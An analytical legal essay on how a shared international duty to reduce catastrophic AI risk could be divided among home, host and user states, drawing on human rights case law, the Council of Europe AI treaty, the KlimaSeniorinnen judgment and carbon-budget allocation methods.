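# How a shared duty to reduce AI risk could be divided among states

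## The duty to be divided, and why dividing it is hard

International law has not settled how to divide responsibility for AI risk among states. Many governments accept that advanced AI could do harm that no single country can contain, and some lawyers argue that human rights law already obliges states to prevent it. But a duty shared by all states does not specify what each one must do. The same problem has existed in climate law since the early 1990s, and in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had its own share of the responsibility. No court has made a similar ruling on AI and no treaty sets each state's share, so most statements about what that share should be are either proposals by particular authors or analogies with climate law.

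Suppose a company with its headquarters in London rents a data centre in Norway, trains a very capable model there, and sells access to hospitals, banks and software firms in Switzerland. The model could help a competent amateur build a biological weapon, or could break into the control systems of a power grid. The United Kingdom is the *home state*, where the developer has its legal seat or its management. Norway is the *host state*, where the data centre is, and Switzerland is the *user state*, where the customers are. Each of them can do something about the danger, so the question is what each owes. Dividing the duty is hard because each can reasonably argue that another should act first: the computers are not in Britain, Norway only supplies buildings and electricity, and Switzerland did not make the model.

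Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause or enable death and destruction on a national or global scale. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) name geopolitical instability, misuse by malicious actors, and human extinction caused by a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive pressure and from failures of governance at 14 to 17% under business as usual. They held the developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" most responsible for dealing with the risks, but this is of limited help in dividing the duty among states because it doesn't specify which governments are responsible.

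A state can act on the risk at the developer, at the computing power or at the point of deployment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists risk assessments and pre-approvals, reports on data centre use, and rules on release as possible next steps for national law, and these match the three states fairly well. The United Kingdom can demand a risk assessment before the company starts training. Norway can make the data centre's operator report who uses how much *compute*, the computing power that goes into training and running models. Switzerland can keep the model off its market until it passes certain tests. But a Swiss refusal would only keep the model out of places like Swiss hospitals, and would not protect against a pathogen designed with it in another country. The paper also proposes denying advanced chips to states that lack a certified regime for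 *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which would involve a fourth state, the one that exports the chips.

### What human rights law already requires

The United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland all belong to the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces. Article 2 protects the right to life, and Article 8 the right to respect for private and family life. Both limit what governments may do to people, but the Court has long held that they also impose *positive obligations*, which are duties to act to protect a right. Human rights treaties bind states, so the company in London has no duties of its own under the Convention. The Convention can affect the company's model, if at all, only through what it requires a state to make the company do.

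The Court developed these duties in cases about more ordinary dangers. Where the police fail to protect a particular person from an attacker, it asks whether they "knew or ought to have known" of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life, a test from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). The standard for dangerous activities is looser, and the state must act even before it knows who will get hurt. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), which followed a methane explosion at a rubbish tip beside a slum, the Court required states to have laws and authorities capable of deterring threats to life. For a hazardous activity, that means rules on licensing, operation, security and supervision. Governments have considerable freedom in choosing how to meet these duties, which lawyers call the margin of appreciation.

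### The argument that states must regulate AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, extend the rubbish-tip line of cases to human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle. As worded in the 1992 Rio Declaration, the principle says that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They argue that it now applies beyond environmental law. It appears in treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and in the World Trade Organization's agreement on food, animal and plant health, and they conclude that it has become a general principle of international law. Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but by their account experts generally put the chance above zero, and that is enough for the principle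 to apply.

Precaution might still only permit states to regulate. To show that states have a duty to do so, Druzin and colleagues rely among other things on the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which in 2011 tied precaution to due diligence and held that a state sponsoring deep-sea mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks". They also draw on the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, holds that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life and can be in breach even if nobody dies. They argue that these standards, together with *Öneryıldız* and the cases that followed it, oblige states to assess the existential risk of AI, license and supervise its development, and prosecute those responsible when things go wrong. They would also like developers to prove their products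 safe before release, but concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks enough international support.

The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on the precautionary principle, and Druzin and colleagues cite the contrary authorities fairly. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said in 1998 that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst holds that general international law confines it to the environment. The Human Rights Committee's endorsement of precaution concerns environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. Without precaution, a claimant would have to show that the risk was foreseeable, perhaps even that it met *Osman*'s test of a real and immediate risk, and extinction by AI fits those tests badly. Engineers understand why rubbish tips explode, whereas Druzin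 and colleagues start from the absence of any scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity at all. They cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead, as evidence that a threat need not be imminent. But the Committee found no breach of the right to life in that case, in part because Australia still had time to act.

The law professor John McGinnis argues that regulation aimed at existential risk from AI should wait, because the benefits of AI are certain and substantial while the risk is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, probably the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. That is a decent policy argument, but it doesn't close the gap in the law. The legal argument looks stronger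 for catastrophes short of extinction. Authorities can foresee and describe an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, and a court could probably find a duty to guard against it without relying much on precaution.

Even if a court accepted the whole argument, Britain, Norway and Switzerland would still know little about what each of them must do. Druzin and colleagues derive a duty for every state, add a duty to cooperate, and leave the form of regulation to later work. They hold that a state must address threats arising from its territory or jurisdiction even when the victims live elsewhere, which points to Britain and Norway. But they offer no rule for dividing the work between those two, or for deciding whether Switzerland owes less because it only buys. Without such a rule, it is unclear whether Norway may do nothing if Britain licenses the company properly.

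*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats safety as something that benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. A government that wants to spend less can therefore rely on other countries' safety spending, and the total ends up too low. The paper also argues that broad cooperation must not diminish the accountability of the leading developers and states. A duty that falls on everyone, without specifying how much each must contribute, makes it easy to weaken that accountability.

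### What climate law adds

The Strasbourg court faced a similar problem with climate change, a harm that many states contribute to and none causes alone. An association of older Swiss women, the KlimaSeniorinnen, and four individual women took Switzerland to the Court in 2020, arguing that its weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. In April 2024 the Court's Grand Chamber found that Switzerland had failed to meet its positive obligations under Article 8, partly because it had never quantified a national limit on its emissions. The Court did not examine whether Switzerland had also violated Article 2.

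The idea that states owe different amounts is older than that judgment. Climate treaties express it as the principle of *common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities*, under which all states must act, but each according to its contribution to the problem and its means of dealing with it. The Rio Declaration based the differing responsibilities on states' "different contributions to global environmental degradation", and the UN climate convention of the same year added capabilities. The two criteria can give different answers, since a rich country with low emissions has contributed little but could do a lot. The principle began as a guide to dealings between governments, but Galvao Ferreira observes in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities* that national courts increasingly use it to interpret what their own governments owe.

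Applying the principle to AI would require a measure of each state's contribution to AI risk, and there is no agreed measure. Climate negotiators can at least argue about tonnes of carbon dioxide. In the invented case, Britain contributed a company and its know-how, Norway contributed electricity and buildings, and Switzerland contributed paying customers. There is no common unit for adding these up.

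### The one binding treaty on AI

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The treaty is meant to keep AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe can join it. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI.

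The Council of Europe's AI treaty does not bind anyone yet. According to the Council, it enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The Union is not a member state, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Britain, Norway, Switzerland and the United States have signed but not ratified it. China has not signed.

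The treaty would not divide the duty among states once in force, either. No article assigns a state a share of a common effort, and the duties fall on "each Party" in the same words. Article 1 has parties graduate their measures by the severity and probability of harm, so a government must do more about a dangerous system than about a harmless one, but the same rule applies to every state. Article 16 requires each party to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

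The treaty also lets parties choose whether to apply its principles directly to private firms, such as the company in London, or take other measures to the same end. GPPi counts this leeway, along with exemptions for national security, among the compromises likely to weaken the treaty. Norway declared on signing that it would apply the principles to private actors, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, which records no declaration from Britain or Switzerland. The European Union's declaration applies to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union, wording that covers sales and use more clearly than training.

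### Who has proposed shares for AI

Many people have proposed stronger agreements, but most of their designs either set one rule for every state or allocate something to companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds for training compute. The ceilings above which nobody may train a model differ by up to a factor of 1,000, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Such a ceiling applies equally to training runs in every country, and doesn't specify how much each government should do to enforce it.

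Schemes modelled on carbon markets come closer to dividing a shared duty, because they start by setting a total. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests that a regulator cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run, and auction revenue would pay for audits and evaluations in countries that lack them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a more drastic scenario by Larsen and colleagues, in which countries agree to cap their total production of compute and robots and sell the permits to the highest bidder. In both schemes the permits go to companies, and the market determines how many each company gets. Christoph also concedes that "Compute is not harm", so even a perfect allocation of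 compute would not allocate risk.

Other authors borrow more loosely from climate law. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* recommends voluntary commitments that states update over time, with testing and verification taken from arms control. Voluntary commitments would in effect let each state choose its own share. Ullah and Sohail's *Regulating AI Across Borders* (2025) proposes a binding treaty with "tiered obligations". A report summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute would apply an overhauled version of common but differentiated responsibilities to AI, but the report is about the carbon emissions of AI computing.

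*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, comes closest to proposing shares. The conference's expert programme, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, objects that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens and have hardly any influence on decisions. It calls for "differentiated responsibility-sharing" according to each country's development level, technological capacity and governance foundation. These criteria reflect a state's means much more than its contribution to the danger, and the proposal doesn't assign them weights. It adds that "technologically leading developers" should be responsible for the risk assessment and governance of frontier models, while affected parties keep rights of supervision. In the invented case,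 that presumably gives Britain most of the responsibility, unless "developers" means the company itself. Norway, which has money and capable regulators but no developer in this case, could be assigned almost any share.

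## How the Court gave Switzerland a share without fixing its size

Switzerland defended itself partly by arguing that it produces only a small proportion of world emissions, and it questioned how far a single state could be held responsible for a problem that needs action from all states. In the invented AI case, Norway could say much the same about a model that belongs to a company in London. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the defence in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, and its reasons show how judges can turn a shared duty into a national one.

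The Court said it would take "some inspiration" from its rubbish-tip cases but develop an approach tailored to climate change. It explained that in the older cases, harm came from a specific source, the people at risk were usually easy to locate, and the authorities could act at the source. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from industry, transport, housing and farming, and they do harm only in aggregate, so one country's emissions are only part of the cause of the heatwaves its residents suffer.

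### Why Switzerland has a share of its own

In paragraph 442 the Court started from the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in Article 3 of the UN climate convention, which the Paris Agreement repeats. It concluded from this that each state has "its own share of responsibilities", and that a state's own capabilities determine what it must do, whatever any other state does or fails to do. A state may not escape its responsibility by pointing to others, even to states outside the European Convention, which include the two largest emitters, China and the United States.

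The principle establishes that each state has a share, but not how to calculate it. Galvao Ferreira notes that no climate agreement has ever listed the benchmarks of equity in its text. Negotiators variously refer to historic emissions, current emissions, emissions per head, and financial or technological means. The Court adopted the principle without choosing among these benchmarks.

Paragraph 443 adds support from outside climate law. In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), the Court had already held two states responsible for one person's suffering. Belgium had sent an Afghan asylum seeker back to Greece, where he faced degrading detention and then destitution. The Court found Greece in violation for how it treated him and Belgium for sending him there. Paragraph 443 also cites the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, whose commentary on Article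 47 of its articles on state responsibility covers cases with several responsible states. Under that commentary, each state's responsibility depends on its own conduct and obligations. The commentary gives the example of several states polluting one river. It also mentions the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which Albania was held responsible for not warning British ships about mines that another state had apparently laid.

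That left what the Court called the "drop in the ocean" argument, that nothing Switzerland did would noticeably affect the climate. In paragraph 444 the Court replied that nobody has to prove that action by the state would have prevented the harm. It is enough that the state failed to take reasonable measures that could have had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. The test comes from cases such as *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), about a teacher's sexual abuse of a pupil.

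Stoyanova (2025), in *In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations*, has two objections to paragraph 444. First, the earlier judgments that used the real-prospect test did not involve harm with causes in many countries, so they are weak authority for applying the test to such harm. Second, the Court did not mention the test again when it decided whether Switzerland had breached its duty. No passage in the judgment identifies a measure that Switzerland should have taken and explains how it would have reduced the danger. The second objection is more serious because it means the Court rejected a defence in paragraph 444 without helping to define the duty.

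### What the share requires

The Court sets out the duty in paragraphs 545 to 550. Under Article 8, a state must "do its part" to protect people from the serious effects of climate change, chiefly by adopting and applying rules capable of reducing them. The Court took the overall aim from the climate treaties and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate change. But it added in paragraph 547 that the global aims cannot by themselves be the test of whether a state has complied. Each state has to define its own path to carbon neutrality, depending on the sources and levels of its emissions and other national circumstances.

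Paragraph 550 is the closest thing in the judgment to a checklist. The Court will look at whether the authorities have had "due regard" to the need to set a timeline for carbon neutrality and either a *carbon budget*, the total they may still emit in that time, or an equivalent measure of future emissions. They also need intermediate targets, evidence that they are meeting them, updates based on the best available evidence, and timely laws. The Court assesses these items together, so a state that fails on one is not necessarily in breach.

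The Court gives states a reduced margin of appreciation, or room for discretion, in setting their aims and a wide one in choosing the means. *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), by Darian Pavli, a judge of the Court, gives a later example of the wide margin. In *Fliegenschnee*, the Court held that nobody has a Convention right to one particular measure, such as a ban on selling fossil fuels.

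Paragraph 548 of the judgment requires each state to take measures with a view to reaching net neutrality "within, in principle, the next three decades". Pavli reads this as a benchmark for every state, with the words "in principle" perhaps giving less developed countries some extra time. Cordelia Bähr (2025), who led the applicants' legal team, argues instead in *KlimaSeniorinnen Judgment* that the three decades describe a global average, since Switzerland had already adopted a net-zero target for 2050 and still lost. But the paragraph places the duty on "each Contracting State", which fits Pavli's reading better, and Switzerland lost for several reasons unrelated to its target date. Even on Pavli's reading, the date doesn't fix a state's share, because two countries that both reach zero in 2050 can emit very different amounts on the way.

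### What the Court left open

Bähr reproduces the questions the judges sent the parties in March 2023, including how to assess each state's "fair share" in terms of a national carbon budget. The applicants wanted Switzerland to bring its emissions below zero by 2030, cutting them by 160% to 200% from 1990 levels, counting measures abroad. Switzerland replied that there was no agreed method, so any figure for a fair share was subjective.

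The Court endorsed neither position. In paragraph 557 it declined to resolve the dispute over several studies that found Swiss policy deficient, because it could decide the case without them. In paragraph 569 it noted the applicant association's estimate that Switzerland would use up an equal per-person share of the remaining global budget by around 2034. On that estimate, Swiss plans allowed more emissions than even an equal per-person approach would permit.

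Switzerland claimed that no established method exists for setting a country's carbon budget. The Court was persuaded by Germany's Constitutional Court, which had rejected a similar claim partly because the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities gives some guidance. It also rejected Switzerland's fallback argument that its climate policy was similar to having a carbon budget, because it doubted that a state could regulate effectively at all without some quantified national limit on emissions (paras. 570–571).

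The absence of any such limit was one of several grounds for the violation the Court found in paragraph 573. Switzerland had aimed to cut emissions by 20% by 2020 but managed an average cut of about 11% between 2013 and 2020. When the Court adopted its judgment, Swiss law also had no targets for 2025 to 2030, because voters had rejected a revision of the law in 2021 and its replacement did not cover that period. Because the Court made an overall assessment, it is hard to say whether it would have found a violation for the missing limit alone.

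### Whether equal shares are now a minimum

Lawyers have read these paragraphs in two main ways. On the more demanding reading, a wealthy state may no longer claim more than an equal per-person share. Bähr goes further and thinks the Court implied that a fair share must be stricter than an equal per-person share. On the other reading, the Court only required Switzerland to choose a number and justify it. Chris Hilson takes roughly this view in Verfassungsblog's *The Meaning of Carbon Budget within a Wide Margin of Appreciation* (2024), where he argues that the violation was having no budget at all. He concedes that paragraph 569 leans towards equal shares, and suspects the Court may have been keeping its options open.

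The best textual evidence that the Court treated equal shares as a minimum is the word "even" in paragraph 569, which suggests that equal shares are a generous allowance that Switzerland still exceeded. But the sentence comes at the end of a summary of the association's estimate, and the Court did not repeat the point when it listed its reasons for finding a violation. Paragraph 550 doesn't mention equal shares either. They would also be an odd minimum for every member of the Council of Europe, since a poorer state could argue that its limited means entitle it to more than an equal share. A post on Völkerrechtsblog describes equal per-person allocation as more controversial than other approaches said to reflect equity in international law, such as responsibility, capability and sustainable development.

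Hilson's reading also has a difficulty. If any number would do, Switzerland could have added up the emissions it already planned and called the total a budget. It offered the Court something close to that, and the Court was not persuaded. Bähr compares the exercise to a child who knows the price of a toy but hasn't checked whether there is enough money in the piggy bank. Pavli similarly writes that "the carbon math would simply break down" unless states somehow convert the global budget into national or regional ones.

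Hilson thinks states have a wide margin of appreciation in setting the budget, and the Court did say in paragraph 572 that the methods determining the details of climate policy fall within a wide margin. Andrew Jackson and Orla Kelleher reply in Verfassungsblog's *Quantifying Fair Share Carbon Budgets* (2025) that a budget is an aim, so the reduced margin applies. Their example is Irish law, which required the country's climate advisers to propose budgets that would bring emissions 51% below their 2018 level by 2030. A country could meet that target by cutting early or by waiting until the last year, but it would emit far more in total if it waited. Jackson and Kelleher seem to have the stronger argument, because the Court listed the budget next to the target date in paragraph 550, just after repeating that states have less freedom in setting aims. But a reduced margin only means that judges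 scrutinise the budget more closely, and it doesn't settle which formula they should apply.

The text therefore supports a duty in between. A state has to produce a figure, relate it to the overall climate goal and be able to defend it as fair. A rich state that claims more than an equal share will struggle to defend its figure, but the judgment does not make exceeding an equal share a violation in itself. Pavli, one of the Court's judges, wrote in June 2026 that questions about each country's fair share "have yet to reach" the Court, which suggests that it has not set a minimum.

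Enforcement of the judgment has not settled the matter either. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, still refers to quantification "through a carbon budget or otherwise". Switzerland has given the Committee its planned emissions from 2020 onwards and labelled them a carbon budget, which Bähr calls incorrect. According to Swissinfo, the Committee wanted Switzerland to show that its method meets the Court's requirements. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the Swiss government refused to set up an independent climate council, which the Committee had invited it to consider. Blick's *Aînées pour le climat* (2026) reported in December that the Council of Europe had again asked Switzerland to clarify its intentions and would return to the case by December 2027.

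### Which supports AI lacks

Applying the Court's reasoning to AI means working from the judgment, which relied on four things that climate law and climate science had already supplied.

| What the Court relied on | What it used this for | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 of the UN climate convention | To conclude that each state has its own share, set by its capabilities | Proposals such as the World Internet Conference's, none of them binding |
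| The Paris temperature goal | To identify the common result that national efforts must serve | None: no treaty sets a tolerable level of catastrophic AI risk |
| An agreed physical unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide | To require a national limit that others can check | Compute, which measures the size of a training run but not its danger |
| IPCC findings | To treat the threat, and the states' knowledge of it, as facts | Expert reports and surveys, without comparable agreement among governments |

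AI has neither of the first two, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty would not supply them. States could in principle negotiate both. A unit is harder, because governments cannot create one by agreement if nobody knows how to measure what they are dividing. A state could count the compute on its territory, but that count would not be a share of anything until someone had worked out how much compute the world can safely use, and for what.

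Part of this scientific support exists for AI. Governments have backed an International AI Safety Report, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. But the Court was helped most by the parties' agreement on the science. Neither Switzerland nor the governments that intervened challenged the IPCC's findings or denied that there was a climate emergency. A government defending an AI case could dispute the danger and call respectable experts in support, at least if the alleged danger is extinction. It would find it harder to deny that AI can help people attack computer systems.

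### Whether general law could carry the duty alone

There is a reasonable case that paragraphs 443 and 444 would be enough for AI, because they rely mostly on law that has nothing to do with the climate. The Court held both Belgium and Greece responsible in an asylum case, although asylum law gave it no formula for dividing responsibility between them. The Commission's commentary applies to any subject on which states have obligations. The Convention already obliges states to regulate dangerous private activities, and the real-prospect test was developed for failures to protect people from other people. If Britain let the London company train a dangerous model without any safeguards, it could hardly defend itself by arguing that Norway should have inspected the data centre.

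These rules may suit AI better than they suit climate change. The Court departed from its older cases because emissions come from countless ordinary activities, whereas frontier models are trained at a limited number of sites by developers a government can identify. A British licence condition could stop the release of a dangerous model, while no single Swiss law could have had a comparable effect on the temperature. If so, a court could apply the real-prospect test to a specific omission, which Stoyanova criticises the Court for not doing in the climate case.

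The first argument against this is that the Court derived Switzerland's share from the climate convention, in paragraph 442, and used its cases on concurrent responsibility only as confirmation, describing its position as "consistent with" them. Those cases also start from obligations that exist without any division of labour between states. Belgium, for example, must not send people to face degrading treatment, and Greece must not inflict it. Even the real-prospect test depends partly on climate law, because the Court said it should be understood in the light of the convention's Article 3, under which states should anticipate and minimise the causes of climate change.

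There are also signs that the Court wants to limit its climate reasoning to climate cases. *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025) discusses *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, a January 2025 decision about hazardous waste dumping in the Campania region. The Court refused to let associations bring that case under the relaxed rule it had created for the KlimaSeniorinnen, which it said reflected the specific features of climate change. This is only indirect evidence, because the refusal concerned who may sue, not what states owe. Claimants would also face a territorial limit, since under paragraph 443 a state is responsible only to people within its jurisdiction, which is mainly its own territory. That is a serious obstacle for someone in Switzerland who wants to complain about Britain.

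The general rules could probably support a duty for each state to take reasonable precautions within its own control, provided the claimant can prove a sufficiently serious risk. That duty would stop governments from excusing themselves by blaming each other. But it would not be a share in the sense of paragraph 442, because the states' efforts would not have to add up to a common total, and a richer state would have to do more than a poorer one only if more was reasonable for it.

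It would also make each state's duty depend partly on what the others do, which paragraph 442 was meant to prevent. Suppose Britain licenses the London company strictly and inspects its work. A Norwegian rule making the data centre report its customers would add little protection against that company's models, so a claimant would struggle to show that the rule had a real prospect of reducing the harm. If Britain did nothing, the same rule might be the only safeguard, and Norway's failure to adopt it would be much easier to condemn.

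## How fair shares are calculated and what courts have done with them

The Strasbourg court required Switzerland to quantify a limit on its emissions but let it choose the method. Any method needs a global total to divide and an *allocation key*, a formula that turns facts about states, such as population or income, into shares. Scientists can estimate the total, within a margin of error, but the key depends on an idea of fairness, and people who disagree about that get very different numbers.

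### Four keys applied to Switzerland

In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 400 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The table shows four ways to divide that budget. The KlimaSeniorinnen gave the Court the first Swiss figure. The other three are rough calculations from rounded public data, and no court has used them.

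| Key | National budget equals | Switzerland's budget from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per person | global budget × share of world population | 0.44 gigatonnes |
| Historical responsibility (from 1990) | (global budget + past world emissions) × share of world population − past national emissions | about 0.24 gigatonnes |
| Capacity to pay | expected national emissions − (cuts the world needs × share of world income) | about −5.3 gigatonnes |
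| Current emissions (grandfathering) | global budget × share of current world emissions | about 0.4 gigatonnes |

The equal split is the easiest to calculate. Switzerland had about 8.7 million of the world's 7.8 billion people in 2020, or 0.11%, so its share of the 400-gigatonne global budget is 0.44 gigatonnes. It emitted about 37 million tonnes of carbon dioxide on its own territory in 2019, and at that rate the budget would last 12 years. Even this calculation involves a choice about risk. For an 83% chance of staying within 1.5°C, the global budget drops to 300 gigatonnes and the Swiss share to 0.33. For a 50% chance, the Swiss share rises to 0.55.

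An equal split of what remains does not account for what each country has already used. The historical key adds past emissions back to the budget, divides the total by population, and then subtracts what each country has emitted. The calculation in the table starts in 1990, when the IPCC published its first report and governments could no longer claim ignorance. Between 1990 and 2019 the world emitted about 1,000 gigatonnes and Switzerland about 1.3, so the Swiss budget is 1,400 × 0.0011 − 1.3, or roughly 0.24 gigatonnes. At the 2019 rate, that would have run out in the middle of 2026. The result is sensitive to seemingly technical details, such as whether the world total includes deforestation and other land use. It does here, and without them the Swiss budget falls to about 0.1 gigatonnes.

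The capacity key divides the required emissions cuts among countries by income, instead of dividing the carbon budget. If the world kept emitting about 40 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide a year from 2020 to 2050, it would emit 1,200 gigatonnes, so it has to avoid 800 to stay within a budget of 400. Switzerland earns about 0.8% of world income at market exchange rates, so it would owe 6.4 gigatonnes of cuts. But it would emit only about 1.1 gigatonnes itself over those 30 years. Even if it had stopped emitting in 2020, it would still owe 5.3 gigatonnes, which it could deliver only by paying for cuts elsewhere or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Comparing incomes by purchasing power would roughly halve what it owes.

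A milder formula for the same idea divides the budget in inverse proportion to income per head. No country's share can then fall below zero, and Switzerland gets a little under 0.06 gigatonnes. So two people who agree that richer countries should do more can still differ by more than 5 gigatonnes on Switzerland's share.

Grandfathering divides the budget in proportion to countries' current emissions. This usually favours rich countries, but Switzerland would get slightly less than under an equal split, because its territorial emissions per head are a little below the world average. Those emissions are low partly because other countries make many of the goods the Swiss buy. The United States is more typical. IGSD's *Memo on Fair Share* (2023), from a Washington research institute, puts the American budget under an equal split at 17.7 gigatonnes from 2018, which the country would have used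 up in about three and a half years. Grandfathering would give it roughly 60 gigatonnes.

Some studies divide the effort by cost, so that countries cut emissions wherever cutting is cheapest. Others combine several keys. The Climate Action Tracker, a scientific project that rates governments' climate policies, pools the results of more than 40 studies. According to IGSD, the Tracker gives each family of keys equal weight, drops the most extreme 10% of results, and calculates how much the world would warm if every government chose the same relative position within its own range. For the United States, this produces a fair share of about minus 4.6 gigatonnes a year by 2050. Pooling avoids the need to choose a single key, but someone must still decide which keys to include, and equal weights are no more neutral than any others.

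### Which keys the law can exclude

Governments understandably call the choice of a key political, since the answers range from 0.44 gigatonnes to minus 5.3. A judge who picked a key would be using a moral theory that voters never endorsed to decide how much their country may emit.

One reply is that the law can rule out some allocation keys without choosing among the rest. Under the Paris Agreement, each government submits a national pledge and explains why it is fair. *National ‘fair shares’ in reducing greenhouse gas emissions within the principled framework* (Rajamani, Jeffery and colleagues, 2021) compares the reasons given in 168 of these pledges with principles of international environmental law, chiefly sustainable development, equity, common but differentiated responsibilities, and special consideration for vulnerable states.

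| Reason for calling the pledge fair | Pledges | Support in the principles |
|---|---|---|
| Small share of world emissions | 111 | Only for the 59 from least developed countries or small island states |
| Emissions per person | 73 | Yes |
| Being a least developed country or small island state | 61 | Yes |
| Progress on the state's own earlier effort | 55 | No |
| Historical responsibility | 37 | Yes |
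| Income per person | 27 | Yes |
| Being in line with the state's own targets | 26 | No |
| Emissions per unit of economic output | 24 | No |
| The year in which emissions peak | 10 | No |
| Least-cost pathway | 8 | No |

The reason states gave most often was their small share of world emissions, and 52 of the states that used it were neither very poor nor small islands. Rajamani and colleagues reject it because the principles treat the environment as a common concern of all states, "big and small". They quote an Australian judge, Brian Preston, who refused permission for a coal mine and pointed out that the world's emissions come from countless small sources. The Dutch Supreme Court, Germany's Constitutional Court and later the Strasbourg court rejected the same defence, so this is probably the firmest of the exclusions.

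Least cost is irrelevant to how large a state's share should be, though it can help the state decide how to deliver that share, for instance by paying for cheaper cuts abroad. Progress on a state's own earlier targets is also a poor basis for setting its share, since those targets may have been unfair. Rajamani and colleagues argue that grandfathering, which preserves the present pattern of emissions, contradicts the climate treaties, which recognise that emissions in rich countries are too high while those of poor countries may need to grow. They also cite the common-law rule that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

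Rajamani and colleagues keep equal shares per person as a method of allocation but say it is "not directly anchored" in the principles of environmental law. They suggest that human rights instruments support it.

The study also shows that these exclusions achieve little by themselves. Rajamani and colleagues collected fair-share estimates from over 40 studies and removed those that relied on least cost or relied heavily on grandfathering. The highest emissions allowance for the United States and Japan fell by only a few percent. The remaining ranges were so wide that if every state emitted the most its range allowed, the world would emit the equivalent of 63 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030, two to three times what the Paris goal allows.

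As a second step, they therefore moved every state down its range by the same percentage (56% for a limit of 1.8°C and 72% for 1.5°C) so that the total fitted. Most of the striking results depend on this step. It leaves the United States and Japan with emissions of around zero in 2030, and Germany, France and the United Kingdom below zero. Of the G20 countries, only India and Indonesia could emit more than in 2010.

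Rajamani and colleagues justify the second step with the duty to prevent environmental harm, the precautionary principle and the temperature goal. These are good reasons for states to aim well below the top of their ranges, but none of them implies that every state must move down by the same percentage. That rule is another allocation key and needs its own justification. The law can exclude the argument that a state is too small to matter, and it can make grandfathering hard to justify, but most of the disagreement over the Swiss figures would remain without either argument.

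IGSD describes another approach to the problem, which young people from Portugal proposed in *Duarte Agostinho*, their case against more than 30 states. They argued that courts should resolve doubts about fair shares against the states, because the states had caused the doubt by never agreeing on a method, and they suggested using the Climate Action Tracker's ranges. The Strasbourg court declared the case inadmissible in April 2024 without ruling on this argument. The argument has some force against governments as a group, but it is less fair to a single government that wanted an agreement and could not get one.

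### Courts that set a figure, and one that refused

Judges have mostly avoided choosing a formula for dividing emissions cuts among states. In *Urgenda*, which the Dutch Supreme Court decided in 2019, they could avoid it because the IPCC had already published a range for developed countries as a group, which was 25 to 40% below 1990 levels by 2020. The Dutch government objected that a range for the group doesn't determine what any one member must do. The judges replied that the government had given no good reason why the Netherlands should do less than the group. Dutch income per head was far above the group's average, and Dutch emissions per head were among the highest. The judges ordered a cut of at least 25%, the bottom of the range.

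This method gave the court a national number without requiring a complete theory of fairness. The judges only had to compare the Netherlands with an average developed country, and the government had to explain any target below that average. The drawback was that the resulting figure was low. IGSD notes the objection that if every country did only the minimum its range allows, the world would miss the Paris goal. The method also works only if someone has already calculated a collective figure for a suitable group of states.

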